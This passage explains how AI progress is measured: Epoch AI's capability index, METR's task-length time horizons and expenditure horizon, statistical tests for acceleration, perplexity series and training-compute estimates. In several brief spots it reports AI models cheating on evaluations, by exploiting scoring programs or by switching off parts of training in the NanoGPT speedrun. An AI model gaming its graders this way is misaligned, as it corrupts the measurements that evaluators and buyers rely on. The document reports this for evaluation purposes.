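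Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to well-known tests. They compared recent benchmarks on which a major developer had published a score with recent ones on which none had. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks with published scores, a gap equal to less than three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave gaps of that size, so the result neither shows tuning nor rules it out.

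Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the ranking, funded the paper and employs two of its five authors. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as independent. The code is public, so a sceptic can refit the model with different benchmarks.

### Where one number misleads

A single number best describes a model that is about equally good at everything. Ho and colleagues looked for exceptions by comparing predicted scores with actual ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a picture was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. This may be because Anthropic puts more effort into programming and Google DeepMind puts more into images. In a separate analysis, Greg Burnham at Epoch AI found that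 general capability and one other factor explained most of the variation in scores. He called the second factor "Claudiness", meaning strength in programming with weakness in vision and mathematics.

Epoch AI's early table has a more extreme case. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small model built for programming, solved 35% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and Llama 2-13B, an older and much larger model, solved 34%. Yet the small model's ECI, its score on the general scale, is 84.5, about 21 points below the larger model's 105.4. The small model may have had more training in mathematics, or it may have seen similar questions before.

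A buyer can check for specialisation by looking at scores within one field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from the tests in each field (the cybersecurity version adds extra tests). A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. If the two values are far apart, the buyer should use the one for the relevant field. Even the field-specific value may not be enough for a narrow task. Zhu compared a general capability scale with models' results on the individual questions of five benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.73, but only 0.10 for chess puzzles.

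The estimated difficulty of a new benchmark is probably too high. When a test is new, most models score close to zero, where the curve is almost flat and a wide range of difficulties fits the data. Suppose a model at 2.65 scores 2%. If the slope is 4, the difficulty is about 3.6, and the best models would reach 50% in under two years at the usual rate. If the slope is 2, the difficulty is about 4.6, and they would need three and a half years. We can't tell which slope is right from such low scores. A wide error bar and scores all below 10% are signs of this problem, and the estimate should not be used for planning until some models have scored well above that.

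The basic formula also assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%. Faulty questions lower the maximum, and guessing raises the minimum. Random guessing gets about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues say that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Because they treat each benchmark as a single item, splitting one test into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any information. The list of benchmarks shows how much of the index comes from each kind of task, and refitting without one kind shows how much it affects the result.

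### Old scores that move

The software fits all models and benchmarks jointly, so a new result for one model can change the values of others. Epoch AI scored o3 at about 144 in an early table and at 147.1 in a table from September 2026. GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, so the gap between the two models shrank from about 6 points to 3. At 13 points a year, the gap fell from five months of progress to less than three, although neither model had changed. The format may explain part of the shift, because the early table lists each reasoning setting separately and the later one gives a single value per model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also rose, from 139.2 at its highest listed setting in the early table to the 142.0 that Gringras and Salahshoor used in their audit of academic papers.

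An analyst should therefore take all the values in a chart from the same edition of the index and record that edition's date. Comparing a new model's score from this month's edition with an old model's score from last year's can overstate or understate progress by several months.

The intervals show which gaps are too small to trust. In the September 2026 table, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an ECI of 144.6, with a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3. This overlaps the intervals for o1 (ECI 142.7) and o3 (ECI 147.1), so the order of the three is plausible but not certain. Older and weaker models tend to be harder to place because fewer people test them. On Zhu's scale, the typical error for the weakest fifth of models was more than twice that for the strongest fifth.

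Some other indices with similar names or purposes use different scales. Anthropic calculates its own ECI, and its values do not belong on Epoch AI's chart because it includes internal benchmarks, according to an online summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, is a simpler measure, a weighted average of scores on a chosen set of benchmarks. This has advantages within one version, because the models take the same tests and the calculation needs no assumed curve. But when the company switches to harder tests, every score falls. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the index with 64.9. In September, after Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3, GPT-6 Astra and the newer Claude Fable 5.1 led with 53 each. Plotting these scores on one chart would make it look as if AI had gotten worse over the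 summer. Comparing models across versions requires some models that the company scored under both, the same kind of overlap that Ho and colleagues used to join benchmarks.

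## Measuring AI by the length of the tasks it completes

METR's time horizon measures AI models by how long tasks take a skilled person, which is a more familiar unit than an ECI point, which has no meaning outside the index. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people two hours, it has a 50% time horizon of two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. METR argued at the time that task length was worth measuring because AI agents, models that use tools and act over many steps, often have the skills for each step but struggle to carry out the steps in sequence.

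Measuring tasks by how long they take a person makes it possible to compare very different models on one chart. In Lee's summary of the estimates, GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, GPT-4 could complete four-minute tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12-hour tasks in February 2026.

### Timing people, then testing models

METR first assembles the tasks. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, ranging from factual questions that take a few seconds to programming jobs of about 30 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing share trades run faster on a graphics processor without losing any features. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

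METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These people average about five years of relevant experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each task usually gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of 2.5 hours, so a very slow person affects it less.) For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

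Next, METR staff choose a harness by trying the model on a small, separate set of tasks, then launch six independent runs on each task in the suite. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, and the reviewers can change the scores of those runs.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

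ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time in minutes. A higher α means a more capable model. Each doubling of *t* lowers the left side by β, so β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which the left side equals 0, and the 80% time horizon is the value at which it equals ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that the family doesn't dominate the fit.

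### An example with Claude Opus 4.5

On the original suite, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 289 minutes but an 80% time horizon of only 27 minutes. METR's David Rein discussed the 50% figure, nearly five hours, on the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

Those two numbers determine the whole curve. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings, and the left side of the formula falls by 1.39 over that distance, so β is about 0.41. A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings shorter than 289 minutes, so the left side is about 0.92, which corresponds to a 71% chance of success. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer, which gives a chance of about 43%.

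Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. A model with a time horizon of almost five hours fails about three in ten one-hour tasks, but completes a good share of tasks that take a person a full working day. The 27-minute figure would therefore be more useful than the 289-minute one to an employer who needs one-hour jobs done reliably.

### Human time is not AI working time

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can complete, not how long the agent spends on them. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for five hours, as people often assume. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. An agent can also run for days without doing a long task in METR's sense. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics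 problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length tends to succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon on the original suite, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the mixed group. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. A model's attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if runs were independent.

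The people METR times are also new to the project, so METR thinks they probably take longer than professionals doing equivalent work in a familiar job. A model with a two-hour time horizon may be able to do work that takes a newcomer two hours but that an experienced employee might finish much sooner.

### The revisions of early 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks estimated to take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities to cheat. It then moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes, and GPT-5's rose much more, from 137 to 214 minutes.

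METR (2026) then found a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when software fits a curve. Correcting it in March reduced the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. By April, Lee was listing GPT-5's time horizon as about three hours. Comparing two models requires values from the same edition, as with the ECI.

### Running out of long tasks

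To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. It was already short of such tasks in February 2026, when it described even its enlarged suite as nearly saturated (METR, 2026).

The error bars on METR's estimates widen as models saturate its task suite. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change an estimate of about 14.5 hours for that model to 8 or 20 hours. METR reported an estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

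Cheating added to the uncertainty. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. The estimate is lower if those runs count as failures than if they count as successes. Sol is behind Mythos Preview on the lowest estimate and far ahead on the highest, so the measure could no longer rank the two.

Harder tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and four attempts at least $32,000 if everyone finished. Lee also doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers willing to spend weeks on one task, since some would have to quit their jobs.

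In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes the human times for the longer tasks as estimates. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgment than on programming. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

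Ratings like these show the direction of change, but there is no obvious way to convert them into hours. METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain hard to establish trends on tasks without a clear test of success.

### Some doublings are easier than others

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂(*t*) in the formula with a curve that could be steep in some places and flat in others, and used the same curve for every model.

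The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, meaning that tasks in that range that take people longer are barely harder for AI. A model whose time horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look equally large on METR's chart.

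A flexible curve will always fit existing data better than a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian also tested theirs on tasks that weren't used to fit it. They divided the task families into five groups, fitted the curve to four, and predicted success on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Two versions of their method beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the methods gave nearly the same curves, so the re-analysis changes estimates of past AI progress more than the latest estimates.

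Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also gives METR's chart some support. They calculated each model's ability without converting it to minutes, then rescaled the results to compare them with METR's. The two sets matched almost exactly (R² = 0.996). The chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability on these software tasks, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading. But the data stop at about 30 hours, and longer tasks may include another flat or steep stretch. Anyone who forecasts that a model will soon complete month-long tasks is assuming that there isn't one.

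### Objections to the method, and METR's replies

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR timed an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its own peers. METR describes these people as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It agrees that its times may be too long, but attributes this to their lack of context, which is a different problem from a small sample.

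*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much this matters. The pseudonymous author used AI to write nearly all of the code. Allowing for the uncertainty in each human time widened the intervals around the models' time horizons by 14%. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%, because if someone gives up on a task after ten hours, the task is probably longer than the successful times suggest. If METR's testers were all faster or all slower than typical professionals, by about as much as individuals normally differ, every time horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

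The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these tests, because an error that affects every task equally shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length could change the slope. For instance, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would seem shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

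The tasks are also much tidier than most work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* cites METR's own "messiness" ratings, on a scale from 0 to 16. The longer tasks in the original study averaged 3.2, and none exceeded 8, while METR would rate writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. METR accepts this criticism, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic score. The gap between test tasks and real work also appears inside AI companies. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its own two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Naam's critique of benchmark charts relies on figures like this.

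In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the 50% standard because it doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main weakness of current AI. He also says that people who claimed Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart ignored how much room was left at 80%. He is right about the room, since Naam's version of the 80% chart puts Mythos Preview at about four hours, well within the suite's range.

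METR replies that the 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects a similar trend at higher levels of reliability. It doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 99% time horizon of about seven seconds, but this depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's answer is reasonable about the rate of progress, but it doesn't help a buyer who needs to know how long a job can be before a model becomes unreliable at it.

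Marcus's other complaint, that the chart covers only software work, is harder to answer. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different time horizons. But the method works only if the time a task takes people predicts whether AI will succeed at it. METR found a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. For much office work, the time a task takes people may not indicate much about how hard it is for AI, in which case a time horizon would not mean much.

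### Comparing AI and people by cost

A time horizon reflects whether a model finishes a task but not what the attempt costs. It also doesn't count partial progress, although much research consists of small improvements. In August 2026, METR proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* defines it as the budget at which an AI agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only below that budget.

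METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both approaches gave an estimate of roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is about $2,500. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that didn't work.

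Suppose an agent gains 1% for $1,500, 1.2% for $3,000 and 1.3% for $10,000. People who need $2,500 for each 1% would gain 0.6%, 1.2% and 4% for the same amounts. The agent is ahead at $1,500, level at $3,000 and far behind at $10,000, so its expenditure horizon is $3,000.

METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run and started them from the highly optimized version of March 2026. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but considered most of them mere adjustments to settings. Some models also cheated, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

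METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 of effort into the speedrun, so even the best result is small by comparison. But the $2,500 figure is very uncertain, and an error in it would change every expenditure horizon. The test also covered only one project and did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

METR's agents also worked alone, whereas researchers usually decide when to use AI and what to ask of it. In theory, a person who uses an agent only where it is good value should do better than either would alone. But in some of METR's earlier studies, people with AI did worse than people without it. METR would like a controlled experiment that compares the same researchers with and without AI, but says it would be hard to organize.

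## Fitting a trend and testing whether the pace has changed

The ECI and METR's time horizon data each list models with their release dates and scores. To get a rate of progress from either list, an analyst fits a line to the points and takes its slope. The slope depends on which models and scale the analyst chooses, when the series starts and how uncertain each score is.

Most analysts fit the trend only to models that set a record when they came out. This keeps the focus on the frontier, but it leaves few data points (METR's January 2026 fit had 11). It also favours lucky scores, because a model that scores too high by chance enters the series and may keep out a slightly better one released a month later.

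Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also tried other selections, including the best score available on each day. A daily record can rise just because developers release models more often. If progress is a steady 12 points a year and a new model comes out once a year, the record is on average 6 points behind what developers can do. With four releases a year, it is only 1.5 points behind, so more frequent releases raise the average record by 4.5 points even though the pace of progress is the same. Epoch AI avoids this by drawing a straight line from each record to the next.

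### Steady growth and rising growth

If a time horizon goes from one hour to two, four and eight hours at six-month intervals, the gains in hours get bigger each time, but the doubling time stays at six months. This is steady exponential growth. It looks like a steepening curve on an ordinary chart and a straight line on a logarithmic one, where each doubling takes up the same height. Growth is faster than exponential only if the doubling time shrinks, say from six months to four and then three, and the line then bends upwards on the logarithmic chart too.

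About 4.5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line on the ECI matches steady exponential growth in time horizons. An upward bend would be evidence of acceleration.

A doubling time of *d* days means growth by a factor of 2^(365/*d*) a year. METR's January 2026 table gives doubling times for three start dates, on both its original tasks and its revised ones:

| Models included | Original tasks | Yearly growth | Revised tasks | Yearly growth |
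|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6× | 197 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 4.6× | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 10× | 89 days | 17× |

After one year, a one-hour time horizon would become 3.6 hours at the slowest of these rates and 17 hours at the fastest. Even small differences in doubling time change the yearly growth a lot. A post titled *METR Time Horizons* rounds the recent doubling time to 3.5 months and puts growth at tenfold a year, while METR's figure of 89 days, about half a month shorter, gives seventeenfold.

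A trend fitted over a long window averages across years when developers built models in different ways, while one fitted over a short window rests on so few models that a single score can shift it. For the revised trend since 2023, METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, which means yearly growth of 4.8 to 10.6 times. It gives no interval for the trend since 2024. After METR added new models in February 2026, Akimov published his own fit in *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal newsletter, and found a doubling time of 100 days since 2024 but 45.5 days over the last six months. It would be reckless to plan around the second figure, which implies growth of about 260 times a year.

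### A worked example on the ECI

In Epoch AI's 2026 figures, the record ECI rose very slowly after GPT-4 came out and then much faster:

| Period | Rise in the record | Length | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to April 2024 | 1.8 | 13 months | 1.7 |
| April 2024 to August 2025 | 22.4 | 16 months | 16.8 |
| August 2025 to September 2026 | 17 | 13 months | 15.7 |

Epoch AI fitted a trend to the data and found that the pace of progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, making it 1.85 times as fast. This is much smaller than the tenfold increase in April 2024 that the figures above suggest.

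The two calculations nearly agree about the later period but differ about the earlier one. The period in the first row of the table starts on the day of a big jump and ends just before the next series of gains. GPT-4 held the record for about a year, and no model since has held it for much more than three months. Epoch AI's fit starts in December 2021, when the record was about 104. The record reached 118.6 with GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and 125.8 with GPT-4 a year later, so the fitted line averages those large gains with the slow year that followed.

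The earlier start isn't obviously right either, because much of the 8.3 comes from a few months around the beginning of 2022, when models had few benchmark scores. GPT-3.5's interval, for example, runs from 104 to 122. Between GPT-3.5 and April 2024, the record rose by only about 4 points a year. Epoch AI says its conclusions hold without the models from before 2023, but the size of the acceleration is much less certain than its existence, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times.

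The pace hardly changed after August 2025. In a later fit by Epoch AI, the record rises in a straight line, at 14 points a year, from September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, so progress on this index has sped up only once.

### Testing for a break

Epoch AI found the April 2024 date by fitting two straight lines that meet at a point. It tried 5,000 possible meeting points and kept the one with the smallest squared errors. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the bent line with a single straight line using AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalise a model for each extra number it needs. The bent line scored better on both. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC. The date was less certain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

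A test like this can also find breaks that aren't there. Ho and colleagues checked theirs on simulated models and benchmarks, where they knew whether the pace had changed. They fitted two lines to the estimated capabilities and counted an acceleration if the second slope was at least twice the first. With a moderate amount of noise, the test detected a real doubling of pace within two to three months. But when the simulated progress was steady, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series.

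Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and the test detects 90% of real doublings. In 100 such situations, the test would raise 18 correct alarms and about 30 false ones. An alarm would be right 37% of the time, which is enough to justify a closer look but not an announcement. On the real data, the method of Ho and colleagues also dated the break to April 2024 and estimated a speed-up of 1.95 times, just too small to trigger an alarm. This adds little to Epoch AI's result, because both use largely the same scores.

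Progress might also have sped up gradually, which Epoch AI's first analysis didn't test for because it modeled acceleration as two straight lines. Its April 2026 report compared eight curves, including a single straight line, a bent line, an exponential and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated this. Predicting new data is a harder test than fitting known data, because an overly flexible curve can fit known data well but tends to predict badly.

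Three of the four measures showed acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. One line for reasoning models and another for the rest described the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Some of that difference may be because developers had less reason to work on other models once reasoning models did better. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data aren't enough to determine whether the pace changed once or is still rising.

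The fourth measure, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the work developers have recently trained them for. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration could have missed a change. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well, so they are weak evidence about abilities such as judgment or persuasion.

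### What can look like acceleration

The launch of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 started an argument about whether progress was speeding up again. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the model seemed to make six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. On Epoch AI's version, outside estimates put it roughly on trend.

Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times larger. A company that makes such a jump gets some of its future progress early, and it can't keep multiplying its spending at that rate. Anthropic had also been behind on the ECI, so it may have been catching up, and a company that is catching up can improve very fast while the frontier moves at its usual pace.

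A one-off jump and a lasting change of pace look the same at first. If the trend is 15 points a year, a single 5-point jump leaves the record 10 points higher after four months, and so does a doubling of the pace to 30 points a year. After a year, the record is 20 points higher with the jump and 30 points higher with the faster pace. Todd therefore wanted to see whether the next one or two major models were also above trend. They weren't on Epoch AI's index, where the pace up to September 2026 was 15.7 points a year.

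Changing the tests can speed up a measured trend even if the models stay the same. On METR's original tasks, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes, which implies a doubling every 172 days between their release dates. On the revised tasks, their time horizons were 3.5 and 320 minutes, which implies a doubling every 151 days. METR considers the revised tasks an improvement but thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

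### Perplexity, a measure taken before post-training

In November 2026, OpenAI published a series of perplexity measurements, which don't depend on benchmarks of this kind. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it hasn't seen. A model that narrows the next token down to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10 (HeadTopics, *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*), and perfect prediction would give 1.

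Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower values mean better predictions. If a model gives the right token a probability of 50% in one place and 25% in another, the values of −ln(*p*) are 0.69 and 1.39. Their average, 1.04, is the log-perplexity, and the perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8.

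OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, those are perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training.

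The perplexity series has a very different shape from the ECI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that perplexity barely moved in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then fell steeply in 2026. OpenAI's models gained about 26 ECI points over those three years. Perplexity didn't reflect that progress because OpenAI measures it on the base model, before post-training, and Pachocki accepts that step-by-step reasoning raises capability without lowering perplexity. Anyone tracking pace by perplexity alone would have thought progress had nearly stopped during the period when the ECI sped up.

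The flat stretch may also be partly an artefact of a change in tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the series doesn't correct for this. If a new tokenizer cuts a passage into 27 tokens instead of 30, each token carries more of the text and is harder to predict. A total of 27 units of error would then average 1.0 per token instead of 0.9, although the model predicts the passage equally well. This could hide real progress after GPT-4 and make the later fall look more sudden. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring error per byte of text, which would remove the problem. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, and the comparison is fair because the model uses the same tokenizer.

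Equal falls in perplexity needn't mean equal progress. Some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable, which limits how far perplexity can fall, and nobody knows where that limit is. Pachocki expects the falls to get smaller as models approach it, even if each one brings a larger gain in ability.

### What a convincing claim must show

Someone who claims that AI progress has accelerated should state the comparison period and show that the result still holds when the period starts a year earlier or later. The scores for old and new models should come from the same edition of the same tests, run in comparable harnesses. The evidence should include several models from more than one developer and cover enough time to rule out a one-off jump. The analyst should also compare the accelerating trend with steady growth on data not used to fit the curve. Agreement between measures is stronger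 evidence when they test different kinds of work.

By this standard, the evidence for a speed-up in 2024 is good, at least for mathematics and programming, but the evidence for a second one in 2026 is not yet good enough. The ECI shows no sign of a second speed-up, and METR's time horizons have become too imprecise to show whether there was one. The evidence for it comes from inside companies: OpenAI's perplexity series and METR's November 2026 estimate, reported by Globaia, that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled.

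Even strong evidence that the pace has changed doesn't show why it changed. OpenAI's perplexity series fell steeply just as AI began to do more of the company's research, but OpenAI attributes most of the fall to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation.

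## Measuring the inputs to AI progress

To explain why AI progress sped up or slowed down, an analyst needs to know what developers put into their models over the same period. The main inputs are compute, data, research labour and money. Compute is the easiest to measure, because an operation is a clear unit and analysts can estimate large numbers of chips from sales figures, power use and company accounts. Data can be counted, but there is no agreed measure of its quality. Research labour is even harder to measure. Money overlaps with the other inputs because it pays for them.

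### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers sometimes publish their training compute. When they don't, analysts have two main ways to estimate it, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains. One is to count the operations from the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the network's adjustable numbers, mostly its weights. For each training token, the network does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. If a model uses only part of its network for each token, only the active parameters count. Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

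The other way is to start from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is typically 30–50% in large training runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. If 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40% utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), they perform 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶), or about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

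An error in utilisation changes the estimate in the same proportion. If the true figure was 30%, the run took 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and if it was 50%, the run took 7.8 × 10²⁵. Errors in different factors multiply, so if utilisation was 30% and the run lasted 60 days instead of 90, the true total is half the estimate.

Peak speed can be uncertain too, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. MedBERT's developers didn't report the precision they used to train the medical language model, and Epoch AI says this missing detail could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, since that avoids guessing utilisation. For many closed models, outsiders lack the details needed for either method. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from secondhand reports of its hardware and training time, and labels the result "speculative", its least certain category.

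As a last resort, analysts can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, by finding how much compute other models needed to reach the same scores. These estimates are unsuitable for studying how compute affects benchmark scores, because they are already based on an assumed relationship between the two.

Both formulas work best for pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently, so an analyst who assumes 40% utilisation throughout will overestimate the total compute. It is also unclear what the total should include. For example, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question of whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote training text for it.

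### Final runs, experiments and customers

Training compute usually means the compute used in the final run that produced a released model. Before that run, a company pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of final runs with total spending on research compute at three companies. They took the two Chinese companies' spending from IPO filings and estimated the cost of the final runs from the models' training compute, assuming a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At those prices, the 90-day run above would cost $65–130 million.

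| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations may differ. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer operations. The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million.

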